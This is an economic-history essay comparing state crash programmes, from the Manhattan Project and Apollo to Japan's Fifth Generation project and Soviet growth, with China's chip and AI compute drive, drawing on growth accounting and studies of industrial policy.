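China's EUV project is a recent attempt by a government to get past a technical bottleneck by concentrating money and people on it. Older attempts have ended, so historians can compare what each government wanted, which input it lacked, how it handled the shortage, and whether it gained a new capability or only more output.

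### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was a crash programme that the US Army began in 1942 to build an atomic bomb before Germany could. It had spent about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, mostly on manufacturing the material for the bombs. More than 80% of the money went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, where the Army's contractors made uranium-235 and plutonium. About 4% went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

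Physicists already had good reason to think that a bomb would work if they had enough uranium-235 or plutonium, but they did not know how to make either in quantity. Uranium-235 is only 0.7% of natural uranium, and it differs so little from the rest that ordinary chemistry can't separate it. In early 1942, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, researchers at Columbia University were working on gaseous diffusion and centrifuges, a group at Berkeley on electromagnetic separation, and another in Chicago on making plutonium. Pursuing four routes at once is expensive, but it reduces the risk that one failure will delay the whole project. If each route had an even chance of working, independently of the others, the chance of all four failing would be about 6%, compared with 50% for a single route.

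The project also abandoned some methods and designs. In a passage of his memoir reproduced in Isegoria's *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects far exceeded* (2025), General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, recalls narrowing the uranium enrichment methods to electromagnetic separation and gaseous diffusion for practical reasons. Neither could supply enough bomb-grade uranium in time on its own. In 1944 the Army added a third method, thermal diffusion, and engineers used all three in sequence. The electromagnetic plant, Y-12, did the last step before the uranium went to Los Alamos, according to the nuclear history blog Restricted Data (2025). In the summer of 1944, Los Alamos abandoned its design for a plutonium gun after finding that it would detonate too early, and moved much of its staff to work on an implosion bomb.

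Y-12 needed enormous magnets, which would normally have copper windings. Groves writes that defence projects wanted far more copper than the country had. In September 1942 he obtained the right to use AAA, the highest priority rating, but taking thousands of tons of copper would have held up other weapons. The Army instead borrowed silver from the US Treasury, almost 15,000 tons according to Atomic Archive. According to Reed's *Bullion to B-fields*, the silver was melted and cast between October 1942 and September 1944. Y-12's *Our Hidden Past* values the loan at $600 million and reports that all but 67 tons went back after the war.

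The silver solved the problem because the government already owned a large, idle stock of a good substitute, which is rare in a shortage. Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM has played a similar role in Chinese chip production, but each chip permanently uses up some of that memory, whereas the Treasury got nearly all its silver back.

Other problems were harder to solve with money. Atomic Archive reports a constant shortage of workers who could meet Y-12's specifications, and some jobs required special clearances. When operators switched on the first magnets in late 1943, the coils short-circuited and the manufacturer had to repair them. Even so, the project tested a plutonium bomb in July 1945. In about three years, the government had gained a capability no country had possessed before.

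### Rationing materials and building ships

Copper was short throughout the American war economy, and priority ratings were a poor way to allocate it. A rating determines which order a supplier fills first, but it does not limit how many orders can have the top rating. If a country has 100 tons of copper and officials give top priority to orders for 150, the ratings no longer determine who gets the metal. Agencies that receive too little then push for an even higher rating.

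The War Production Board replaced this system for the main metals with the Controlled Materials Plan, which was fully in force by mid-1943. The Board estimated the supply of steel, copper and aluminium for each quarter and gave the Army, the Navy and other agencies fixed tonnages, which they divided among their contractors. Because the Board could not allocate more metal than it expected to have, agencies had to cut programmes openly instead of learning later that their factories were waiting for parts. Rationing did not increase the supply of copper, but it made a factory less likely to receive enough steel for 100 tanks and only enough copper for 60.

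During the Second World War, the US government wanted to build cargo ships faster than German submarines could sink them, but it was short of shipyards, skilled shipbuilders and modern engines. For these vessels, called Liberty ships, the Maritime Commission chose a simple design based on a British one, with an old type of steam engine because the Navy needed the available turbines. It paid for new yards, where workers welded large prefabricated sections together instead of riveting hulls plate by plate. American yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships. The first ones took about eight months each, but by 1944 the average was about six weeks.

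Economists have often used the ships as evidence of learning by doing, which they describe with a learning curve:

hours per ship = a × n^(−b)

Here n is the number of ships that a yard has built, a is the hours needed for the first one and b is the rate of learning. If b is 0.32, each doubling of n cuts the hours by 20%. But b also includes gains from anything else that improved while the yards were at work, such as their equipment. Suppose output per hour doubled while equipment per worker tripled. If equipment has a weight of one-third in production, tripling it would raise output per hour by a factor of 3^(1/3), or 1.44, leaving only a 1.39-fold gain for learning. Equipment would account for about half of the improvement.

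Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that estimates of how fast the yards learned depended on whether he included investment records from the US National Archives. His data also indicate that the yards achieved part of the measured productivity gain by letting quality fall. Some welded hulls cracked, and a few broke in two. Earlier researchers had estimated that the yards forgot much of what they had learned, but Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found rates of forgetting that were much lower and possibly zero.

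The programme delivered an enormous quantity of a product the world already knew how to make. It also gives a reason not to forecast the yields of a company such as SMIC from its cumulative output alone. If new equipment produced much of the shipyards' improvement, a chipmaker that can't buy the best machines should expect its yields to improve more slowly as its output accumulates.

### Apollo

In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. The programme cost about $25 billion, and its spending peaked in 1966, when NASA received more than 4% of the federal budget.

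Weight and time were the main constraints on Apollo. Every tonne sent to the Moon required many tonnes of rocket and fuel at launch, and a single craft that flew there, landed and flew home would have needed a larger rocket than the Saturn V. In 1962 NASA instead chose to send a small lander down to the surface while the craft for the journey home stayed in lunar orbit. Many of its engineers had at first thought this too dangerous. NASA saved time by testing the whole Saturn V at once instead of one stage after another.

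Apollo suffered a major delay despite its funding. A fire during a ground test killed three astronauts in January 1967, and NASA flew no crew for the next 21 months while engineers redesigned the spacecraft. NASA still landed astronauts on the Moon in July 1969, within Kennedy's deadline.

Spending had already been falling for three years by then. In 1970 NASA cancelled the last three planned missions, and it flew its final Moon landing in December 1972. The fixed goal made success unmistakable, but once the United States reached it, Congress had little reason to keep funding the programme. A state that builds data centres has no such end point, because it has to replace its chips every few years or fall behind. A burst of spending like Apollo's would therefore give it only a temporary lead.

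### China's steel campaign of 1958

In August 1958 Chinese leaders publicly committed the country to producing 10.7 million tonnes of steel that year, twice the output of 1957. China had too few modern furnaces, too little coke and too few trained metalworkers, and it could not build large steelworks in four months. But it had rural labour, and local officials mobilised tens of millions of people to build and run small furnaces, which villagers fed with scrap, cooking pots and farm tools.

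The government announced that it had beaten the target with 11 million tonnes, but it later said that only about 8 million were usable. Much of the village metal was brittle and full of impurities, because the furnaces ran too cool, the fuel often contained sulphur and nobody could control the chemistry. Usable output still rose by about half, largely because of the modern mills. The campaign also took workers away from the harvest and contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

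Officials met the target, which was easy to measure, but tonnage was a poor guide to what China needed. Reporting bad metal as steel was safer for them than admitting they had missed the quota. A compute programme that rewards local governments for racks or nominal EFLOPS gives them a similar incentive. The damage should be smaller, because a buyer can test a chip much more easily than Beijing could inspect hundreds of thousands of furnaces.

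### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Project in 1982. It cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa (1993) in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*. The aim was to build a new kind of computer for "knowledge information processing", one that would draw conclusions from stored facts and rules. Shapiro (1992) recalls in *Report* that the project was also meant to refute the charge that Japan only exploited knowledge from abroad.

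Its research institute, ICOT, chose to build on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes logical inference as the central function of future computing. ICOT's engineers designed specialized parallel machines to perform inference quickly. They completed five models, the largest with 512 processors, according to IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*.

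Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993), in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*, report that the project's machines reached their planned speed of about 150 million logical inferences per second and ran an excellent system for parallel logic programming. But ICOT's applications never got past demonstrations. Feigenbaum and Shrobe write that the Japanese computer makers that supplied the staff became disenchanted because the project lacked useful applications and used a programming language outside the mainstream.

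Ordinary processors were also improving every year. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, notes that critics could accuse ICOT of naively trying to leapfrog them. The Fifth Generation project lasted eleven years. If a special design starts out ten times as fast as a standard processor, and standard processors improve by 50% a year, the advantage disappears in less than six years unless the designers keep improving it too.

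ICOT divided the project into three stages and reviewed the results of each to set the plans and budget for the next, according to *R&D History of the FGCS Project*. The reviews could change the details, but logic programming was part of the project's definition, so ICOT could hardly drop it.

How harshly to judge the result depends on what the money was for. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) thought the economic impact was probably close to zero, but argued that this was the wrong test for basic research, which might bring benefits much later. More than thirty years on, logic programming still has uses, but the leading AI systems rest on other methods. Tick, who had worked at ICOT, counted one side effect, the training of a generation of computer scientists, among the project's less obvious successes. Several of them became professors. He offered this as an opinion,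 not a measurement. His claim is plausible, though Japan could probably have trained 100 engineers for less.

### Strategic Computing

Fear of the Japanese project helped DARPA, which funds research for the US military, to raise money for its own programme, Strategic Computing. DARPA spent $1.0 billion on it between 1983 and 1993, according to Roland and Shiman's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002). The agency wanted machines that could see, hear, speak and think, and that ran ten billion instructions per second. DARPA commissioned the history but later withdrew its funding, and the historians never got full access to the agency's records.

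Under the plan, better chips would make new parallel computers possible, the computers would run AI software, and the software would serve three military applications. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* describes the applications as a way to appeal to the armed services: robotic vehicles for the Army, battle-management software for the Navy and a pilot's assistant for the Air Force.

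Hardware advanced faster than software. DARPA helped turn massively parallel computers, which divide a problem among many processors, from a doubtful idea into commercial products. But most AI programs of the time worked step by step, which made them hard to divide. In 1993 congressional auditors accused DARPA of overemphasising hardware while the software was still too primitive to make such machines useful. The applications depended on expert systems, programs that reason from rules supplied by specialists, and researchers failed to produce one general enough to reuse for different tasks. Computer vision also fell far short of what the robotic vehicle needed.

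Strategic Computing's speech recognition work met or exceeded its targets, and the Navy got two useful planning systems. Roland and Shiman also report a claim that one logistics program contributed enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything DARPA had spent on AI under Strategic Computing. But they conclude that the programme failed by its own standard because its parts were never combined into a thinking machine. Its managers tried at least eight schemes for coordinating the work, and most left before their scheme had been fairly tested. By the end of the 1980s DARPA had moved its effort to high-performance computing for scientific problems. Strategic Computing ended in June 1993 without a public assessment.

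Insufficient computing power was still part of the problem. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the history, suggests that many of the goals may have been premature, and a comparison with today's chips supports that view. The machine DARPA hoped for would have run ten billion instructions per second. A single H100 can perform about 200,000 times as many 8-bit operations, a gap so wide that the difference in units hardly matters. Researchers in the 1980s were already experimenting with neural networks, the basis of modern AI, but they could not have trained anything like a current model on any computer DARPA could buy. A tenfold build-out would have left them short of both methods and compute.

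### Soviet copies of IBM computers

In the late 1960s, the Soviet government decided to base a new family of computers on the American IBM System/360. Soviet organisations were using many incompatible machines, and a common design would let them share programs and use the large body of software already written for IBM's computers. Reliable figures for the project's cost are hard to find.

Copying IBM's System/360 removed the risk of backing a design that didn't work, but Soviet factories still struggled to make reliable integrated circuits and disk drives, and Western export controls restricted what they could buy. IBM had announced the System/360 in 1964, and the first copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling its successor. Soviet-bloc factories eventually built more than 10,000 machines, so the programme did supply many more compatible computers.

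A country that copies a foreign computer stays behind by at least the time the copy takes to reach production. If the leader's computers improve by 25% a year and a copy takes eight years, even a perfect copy will perform only one-sixth as well as the leader's current product. The Soviet Union would probably have lagged even if it had developed its own designs, as critics argue it should have. Some of those designs were impressive, but they would have needed the same circuits and disk drives. China faces a similar choice in chip software, where compatibility with Nvidia makes existing programs easier to use but leaves Nvidia in control of the standard.

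### Conditions for success

The cases differ in how officials tested success, whether engineers knew at the start how to reach the goal, and whether managers could abandon a failing method.

| Programme | Test of success | Route understood at the start | Dropped failing methods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | A nuclear explosion | Mostly | Yes | New capability |
| Liberty ships | Cargo ships delivered | Yes | Little need | Quantity, with some loss of quality |
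| Apollo | A landing and safe return | Mostly | Yes | New capability, then closure |
| Steel campaign | Tonnes reported | Not for village furnaces | Too late | Quantity, partly unusable |
| Fifth Generation | Working prototypes at a set speed | No | Not the central one | Prototypes and trained people |
| Strategic Computing | Three military applications | No | Yes, along with the goal | Faster computers and some useful software |
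| Soviet copies | Compatibility with IBM | Yes | No | Quantity, years behind |

Chinese officials reported more steel than the plan required, and ICOT reached its planned speed, but having a measurable target was not enough to make either programme succeed. The Manhattan Project and Apollo were helped by a test that nobody could pass with a poor substitute. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a set of tasks that developers haven't seen and that resemble the work a government wants done.

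Understanding the physics mattered more than the size of the budget. The engineers at Oak Ridge struggled to separate uranium-235, but they knew what they needed and could measure how much they had. The researchers on Strategic Computing did not know how far they were from a thinking machine, so they could not tell whether another billion dollars would be enough. Modern AI falls between the two. Developers can use scaling laws to predict roughly how far a larger training run will lower a model's loss, so that part of a build-out resembles the Manhattan Project's plants, while the search for better methods is closer to Strategic Computing.

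Freedom to change methods helps only if the goal stays fixed. NASA changed its route to the Moon but kept the goal of landing there. DARPA changed the goal itself, from machine intelligence to fast scientific computing, so its managers could point to progress without having achieved what Congress had paid for. A government that finances several chip designers gets some of the protection the Manhattan Project gained by pursuing several methods at once, but only if it is willing to close the unsuccessful ones. That protection is much weaker if the designers all depend on SMIC's production lines, because their risks of failure are then not independent.

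These seven programmes can't show which of the three conditions was responsible for the outcomes, because three yes-or-no conditions can combine in eight ways. Historians also choose programmes that became famous, usually for a spectacular success or failure, and a condition can look decisive only because the outcome is known. The Soviet Moon programme is a useful check because it had the same clear test of success as Apollo and much the same physics, but its N1 rocket failed on all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972. Its designers had less money, started later and never tested the whole first stage on the ground.

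The wartime programmes also had goals that could be completed, such as a working bomb or enough cargo ships to supply an army. A government developing AI has no point at which it can declare the work complete, and its rivals keep improving in the meantime, much as IBM and the makers of standard processors did.

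## Statistical studies of Soviet growth and state-led industries

Statistical studies can draw on more evidence than the histories of seven programmes, because some governments added equipment for decades and others supported only certain industries or regions. The Soviet Union is the best-studied case of a state that built up capital much faster than its workforce grew. A government takes the same risk if it adds chips faster than it gains people who can use them.

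### Growth accounting

Growth accounting divides a country's growth into a part that comes from using more inputs and a part that comes from using them better. With two inputs, the formula is:

growth of output = s × growth of capital + (1 − s) × growth of labour + growth of productivity

Here s is the weight on capital, which economists usually set equal to capital's share of national income, often about one-third. Suppose capital grows by 9% a year, labour by 1% and output by 5%. Capital then contributes 3 percentage points and labour 0.7. The remaining 1.3 points are growth in total factor productivity, or productivity for short. Economists don't measure this term directly but calculate it as the growth that capital and labour don't explain, so it includes the effects of better technology but also of bad harvests and errors in the data.

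Most of the growth in this example is extensive, meaning it comes from adding labour and capital rather than using them more productively. Soviet growth was also mostly extensive. *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (Allen, 2001) gives these growth rates, in per cent per year, from earlier work by the economist Gur Ofer.

| Period | Output | Capital | Labour | All inputs, including land | Productivity |
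|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–40 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| 1950–60 | 5.7 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 1960–70 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 1970–75 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| 1975–80 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 | −0.4 |
| 1980–85 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 0.7 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

Inputs account for about 70% of growth in the 1950s. By the early 1980s the capital stock was still growing by more than 6% a year, but output growth had fallen by more than half and productivity was falling. The productivity estimates in the last column assume a constant weight on capital. If an extra 1% of capital adds less output than it used to, the calculation attributes too much growth to capital and understates productivity growth.

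### Two explanations that fit the same data

In 1970 Martin Weitzman dropped the assumption of a fixed weight. He fitted the constant-elasticity formula to data on Soviet industry from the 1950s and 1960s and estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.403, with a weight on capital of 0.639. If that weight applies at the start, an extra 1% of capital raises output by 0.64% at first, by 0.39% once capital per worker has doubled, and by 0.19% once it has quadrupled.

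By Ofer's figures, Soviet capital per worker roughly quadrupled between 1950 and 1970. Capital growth of 8% a year would therefore have added about 5 percentage points to output growth at the beginning of the period and only 1.5 at the end, even if technology had kept improving at the same pace. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor had been 1, it would have kept adding 5 points. In Weitzman's account, Soviet growth slowed because the country had too few workers for its machines.

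Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, used CIA output estimates for the whole economy from 1950 to 1987 to test whether falling returns to capital explained the slowdown in Soviet growth. They estimated an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 0.37 and found that productivity grew about 1.1% a year in every decade, so the falling return to capital could account for the entire slowdown. They also found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after adjusting for investment and education.

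*The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited* (Beare, 2008) identified a simple error in Easterly and Fischer's model. *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?* (Saul, 2017) explains that they had let the rate of technical progress differ between decades in a way that made the level of technology jump when the decade changed. If progress slowed from 2.9% to 1.35% a year after ten years, for example, their equation implied that technology got about 14% worse overnight. The data show no such collapse, so the estimates showed steady progress. Beare's correction lets the growth rate change without a jump, which raises the estimated elasticity of substitution to 0.75 and makes the estimated rate of technical progress fall in every decade.

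| Estimate | Elasticity of substitution | Productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| Weitzman, Soviet industry, 1950s and 1960s | 0.40 | Steady |
| Whole economy, original 1995 result | 0.37 | About 1.1% a year throughout |
| Same data, corrected in 2008 | 0.75 | From 2.9% a year in the 1950s to −0.1% in the 1980s |
| Separate study, 2015 | About 0.25 | Falling |

Easterly and Fischer accepted the criticism. In their *Reply to Brendan Beare* (2008), they changed the model and again found a low elasticity, although Saul notes that in the new model productivity growth also declined strongly. The 2015 study in the table, *Productivity versus elasticity*, also finds a low elasticity and declining productivity growth, and concludes that it can neither reject nor support Weitzman's explanation. The estimated elasticity also depends on the data, rising from 0.37 to 0.69 when Saul replaced the CIA's output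 and labour series with the Conference Board's.

More careful statistics are unlikely to settle this. Soviet capital per worker rose in almost every year, so a return that falls as capital accumulates and a rate of progress that falls over time look nearly the same in the data. Simon writes in *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition* that Beare himself thought we could learn almost nothing about the elasticity from the data. All four estimates are below 1, which gives Weitzman some support, but none should be used as the elasticity between chips and researchers.

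### Misdirected investment

Allen argues that the low elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is an illusion. Economists who fit a production formula assume that firms choose the cheapest mix of inputs, but Soviet enterprises did not. If planners spend billions on equipment that produces nothing, recorded capital rises while output doesn't, and the fitted formula makes it look as if capital can't replace labour.

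He compares the Soviet Union with Japan. Both countries invested heavily, and by 1989 investment had reached 35% of GDP in the Soviet Union and 38% in Japan. Japan started out poorer, with income per head of $1,873 in 1950 against the Soviet Union's $2,834, but by 1989 it had $17,757 and the Soviet Union $7,078. If heavy investment must eventually run into a shortage of workers, Japan should have stagnated too. Easterly and Fischer had noticed the same contrast and suggested that planned economies might be worse at replacing labour with capital, though this is hard to test with only one planned economy.

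Allen's industry figures are more persuasive. Between 1975 and 1985 the capital stock grew by about 70% in electricity generation and by 62% in coal mining. Electricity output rose by half, but coal output rose by only 4%, even though the mines also took on a quarter more workers. A general shortage of labour can't explain such a difference between industries in the same country. Allen blames two decisions from the 1960s. Planners began modernising old factories instead of building new ones. As the mines and oil fields of European Russia ran down, planners also spent enormous sums on replacements in Siberia instead of importing raw materials or using less.

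The steel industry is an example of how expensive the first decision was. Soviet planners calculated that adding capacity at an old steelworks cost 55% more than adding it at a new site. Yet during the 1970s the share of iron and steel investment spent on rebuilding and expanding existing plants rose from 60% to 80%. Between 1975 and 1985 the industry's capital grew by 55%, while its output grew by 10%.

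But Allen calculated his industry productivity figures with a fixed weight of 0.3 on capital, so they exaggerate the decline if the elasticity really was low. He also reports that a shortage of workers left 10–12% of newly added capital unused in the 1970s. Both explanations may therefore be partly right. *Technical change and the postwar slowdown in Soviet economic growth* (Kukić, 2024) separates the efficiency of capital from that of labour and finds that the decline came from capital, specifically buildings rather than machines. Kukić suggests that poor investment policy and a lack of workers left many buildings unfinished and idle. The closest equivalent for compute is a data centre shell with no grid connection, chips or customers.

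### Soft budget constraints

The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the idea of a soft budget constraint to explain why enterprises would keep asking for investment they could not use well. A firm has a soft budget constraint if it expects the state to cover its losses. In an appreciation quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021), Gérard Roland explains that loss-making state enterprises never closed, so their managers hardly cared what inputs cost and kept demanding more of them. Demand outran supply across the economy, and the shortages gave managers another reason to hoard.

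A government can have sound reasons to rescue a failing project, even if it would have been better off with a policy of never doing so. Suppose a province has spent 10 billion yuan on a data centre that turns out to have few customers. Finishing it costs another 3 billion, and the finished building will be worth 4 billion. The province gains 1 billion by going ahead, so it pays, and ends up having spent 13 billion on something worth 4 billion. It would have done better to announce beforehand that it would never rescue such a project, but nobody would believe the announcement, because finishing is worthwhile once the first 10 billion is spent. A developer who expects a rescue has little reason to look for customers before building, and it is this expectation, rather than any single rescue, that weakens the incentive. Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003), in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*,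 compare the theory with other problems in which a promise made today is not worth keeping later.

Soft budgets can also help. Allen's *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, which summarises his 2003 book *Farm to Factory*, simulates the Soviet economy of the 1930s under different policies. In the simulations with investment directed to heavy industry, replacing hard budgets with soft ones raised GDP in 1939 by 20%. The countryside then had millions of people with little useful work. Factories with soft budgets hired them even when they produced less than their wages, and this still increased the country's output. By the 1970s there was no such reserve of labour. Factories in the Russian Republic that received money for reconstruction increased their workforces by 18%, and had to draw those workers from other jobs.

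The simulation's results depend on its assumptions about how many rural workers were idle. If those assumptions are right, the value of loose funding depends on whether the country has unused inputs to combine with the new capital. In this respect, a country with many engineers who can't get chips is closer to the Soviet Union of 1930 than to that of 1975.

### East Asia as a test

Other countries with high investment can be used to check the theory, because economists made predictions about them in advance. In *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995), Alwyn Young applied growth accounting to four fast-growing East Asian economies from 1966 to about 1990. He estimated that productivity grew 2.3% a year in Hong Kong, 2.1% in Taiwan, 1.7% in South Korea and only 0.2% in Singapore. Singapore's output grew 8.7% a year, so nearly all of its growth was extensive. Soviet productivity growth in the 1950s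 was 1.6% a year, close to South Korea's.

In *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994), Paul Krugman used Young's early results to argue that Singapore's growth had to slow, as the Soviet Union's had. Singapore had raised the employed share of its population from 27% to 51% and its investment from 11% to more than 40% of output, and it could not repeat either increase. Easterly and Fischer went further, warning, in Simon's summary, that other countries that relied on extensive growth would stagnate as the Soviet Union had.

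Krugman was right that growth in all four economies would slow, but the comparison with the Soviet Union was wrong, because none of them stagnated. South Korea was growing quickly again within two years of the region's 1997 financial crisis, which some readers had taken as proof of Krugman's argument. A recovery that fast is not what we would expect if returns to capital had been exhausted. Singapore's income per head, adjusted for price differences, has since overtaken that of the United States, and Taiwan and South Korea are home to TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix.

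Young's estimates of productivity growth may have been too low. Chang-Tai Hsieh pointed out in 2002 that the return on capital in Singapore should have fallen steeply if the country had accumulated capital without becoming more productive. Market data showed no such fall, and productivity growth calculated from wages and returns on capital was about 2 percentage points a year higher than Young's estimate. The East Asian economies also imported modern equipment and sold much of their output abroad, to customers who were free not to buy it. Heavy reliance on extensive growth is therefore a reason to expect a slowdown, but it does not reliably predict what happens afterwards.

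### Shipyards, heavy industry, chips and the cost of support

Growth accounting divides past growth into the contributions of inputs and productivity, but it can't show how the economy would have grown without the state. More recent studies try to estimate this by finding a comparison or constructing one with a model.

Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, studied Chinese shipbuilding, which the government named a strategic industry in 2006. China did not publish its subsidies, so the researchers inferred them from shipyards' behaviour. They modelled how shipyards around the world decide whether to enter the industry, expand and accept orders, given prices and costs. After 2006, Chinese yards behaved as if their costs had suddenly dropped, and the size of the drop gives an estimate of the government's support. The researchers then ran the model without that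 support.

A study of Chinese shipbuilding found that government support between 2006 and 2013 raised investment in the country's shipyards by about 140%, more than doubled the number of new firms and increased China's share of the world market by over 40%. About 70% of the extra output replaced ships that other countries would have built, and the Chinese builders' added profits covered well under a third of the cost of the support. Subsidies for new firms were the most wasteful, since they attracted small, inefficient yards, many of which stood idle after world trade collapsed in 2008. Subsidies for production and investment were less wasteful, and would have been more effective if the government had favoured productive yards and spent more in the slump, when adding capacity was cheap. One weakness of the method is that if Chinese yards became more efficient in 2006 for some other reason,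 the improvement would be counted as a subsidy.

Nathan Lane's *Manufacturing Revolutions* reaches a more favourable conclusion about South Korea. In 1973 President Park's government, worried that the United States would withdraw its troops, began directing cheap credit and tax breaks to heavy industries such as steel, shipbuilding and electronics. The drive ended in 1979 after his assassination. Lane found that the chosen industries and the rest of manufacturing had grown at similar rates before 1973, but that the chosen ones then grew by roughly 80% more and kept their lead after the support stopped. Industries that bought their products, such as users of steel, also gained.

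Part of that 80% could reflect losses in the other industries, because a bank that lends more to a steelworks may lend less to a textile mill. Lane looked for this and found little sign of it, but his method measures the gap between the two groups better than the gain for the whole country. The different results for ships and for South Korean industry are compatible, because the shipbuilding study tested whether the money paid for itself and Lane tested whether the industries grew. China's shipbuilding policy would also be a clear success if judged by growth.

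Governments often justify chip subsidies by learning, the effect that economists looked for in the Liberty shipyards. Irwin and Klenow (1994) found that makers of memory chips cut costs by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) used a model of contract chipmakers and a count of government support drawn from policy documents. They find that learning exists but is smaller than commonly believed, and that much of it crosses borders, partly because chip designers carry lessons from one factory to another. They call the estimates preliminary. They also find that China's subsidies were not unusually large for the size of its market. Weaker learning gives a subsidised factory less of a head start. Learning that crosses borders helps latecomers, but only while foreign firms are willing and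 allowed to share.

*Industrial Policy in China* (2025), by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao of the International Monetary Fund, estimates that China's cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap loans and cheap land together cost about 4% of GDP a year. In its model, a supported industry keeps expanding until an extra yuan of inputs produces less there than it would elsewhere. This misallocation lowers China's total productivity by an estimated 1.2%, which is far from a Soviet collapse. The loss is in the level of productivity, so China produces about 1.2% less every year from the same inputs, but this does not imply that growth keeps falling. The calculation leaves out benefits such as later learning or military security.

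### Wartime production and public research

Compute programmes are more urgent than ordinary industrial policy, which makes the Second World War a useful comparison. Two economic historians reached opposite conclusions about how the American mobilisation affected productivity.

Ethan Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* (2024) uses archival records of American aircraft plants. Because the government might have sent its orders to the best plants, Ilzetzki relied on changes in military strategy, which raised demand for some types of aircraft for reasons unrelated to how productive a plant was. Plants that got more orders became more productive, measured in aircraft rather than dollars. The gains came mostly from plants already near full capacity, which improved their methods, bought more parts from other firms and did more to prevent absenteeism.

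Alexander Field found in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022) that productivity in manufacturing as a whole was lower in 1948 than in 1941. Factories had to switch from familiar products to unfamiliar ones. Shortages of materials left machines idle, and firms hoarded whatever they could get. Much of what they learned about building bombers was of little use after the war.

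Ilzetzki and Field can both be right because they measure different things. Suppose a factory scores 100 for productivity when it makes cars. The government orders it to make aircraft engines, and its score drops to 40 before climbing to 80. A study that begins with the first engine finds that productivity doubled, while one that begins with the last car finds that it fell by a fifth. Ilzetzki measures the effect of an additional order on a plant already making aircraft. Field measures the total effect of the mobilisation, including the cost of switching and the disruption that one plant's orders caused at others. Field's measure is the relevant one for a government deciding whether to start a crash programme. After the programme starts, Ilzetzki's result suggests that a shortage can push managers to make improvements they would otherwise have put off.

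Wartime research had longer effects than wartime production. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) compared places and technologies that received more funding from the Office of Scientific Research and Development with those that received less. The Office placed more than 2,000 contracts for work on radar, medicine and other military needs. The places that received more kept producing more patents until at least the 1960s, long after the contracts had ended, and gained high-technology firms and jobs. Researchers and companies had gathered there, and others followed.

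Space spending seems to have had more ordinary effects. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley used intelligence reports to identify technologies in which the Soviet Union was strong, then compared American counties that had specialised in them before the space race with counties that had not. NASA's contracts raised manufacturing output, employment and investment in space-related industries. But the effect was about as large as economists usually find for other government spending, so spending the money on research brought no exceptional benefit. Both studies compare places, and a county can gain by drawing engineers from its neighbours. Kantor and Whalley checked for this and concluded that migration made little difference to the national effect.

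### From steel and ships to chips

Chips lose value much faster than most of the capital in these studies. Allen assumed that Soviet capital wore out at 3% a year, so a factory that stood idle for two years kept 94% of its value. If the performance that a dollar buys improves by 30% a year, as Berg and Ho assume, chips that spend two years in storage are worth only 59% of their price. This makes the idle buildings in Kukić's study and the idle shipyards in Barwick and colleagues' more worrying as precedents. It also weakens the comparison with the Soviet slowdown, in which capital accumulated for forty years. Chips are replaced within a few years, so a government's bad purchases don't accumulate for as long, although the buildings and power lines remain.

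Shipbuilding is the closest parallel to the uncertain demand for compute. Both industries build capacity years before they know how many customers they will have, and governments are tempted to support new entrants because each one adds to the number of firms. A data centre has an advantage over a shipyard, though, because its owner can move chips from training to serving users, or rent them to another company. That makes a complete loss of demand less likely if the chips suit more than one kind of work and the site has a fast enough connection. A soft budget constraint would undo much of this advantage, since an owner who expects a rescue has less reason to find new customers.

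Waste also does more harm in AI compute than it did in steel, because the frontier keeps advancing. A tonne of Soviet steel was as useful in 1980 as in 1970, so a planner who hit the same target every year at least didn't lose ground, whereas a compute programme that does so falls behind. South Korea's heavy industries faced improving foreign competitors too, but they could buy modern plant and licences abroad. China can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, so Lane's results are probably too encouraging as a guide to its chip factories. They fit AI software better, since a latecomer can still copy published methods.

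## China's programme as observed, from installed capacity to actual use

The history of Soviet investment and Chinese shipbuilding suggests that a state-led compute programme will build some capacity it can't use well. China's programme has now run long enough to check this. Its reported AI computing capacity reached 2,592 EFLOPS in September 2026, the second-largest in the world, but Chinese commentators estimate that well under half of it is in use. Both figures are hard to interpret, because officials don't fully explain how they count capacity and "use" has several meanings.

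### From western data centres to a national network

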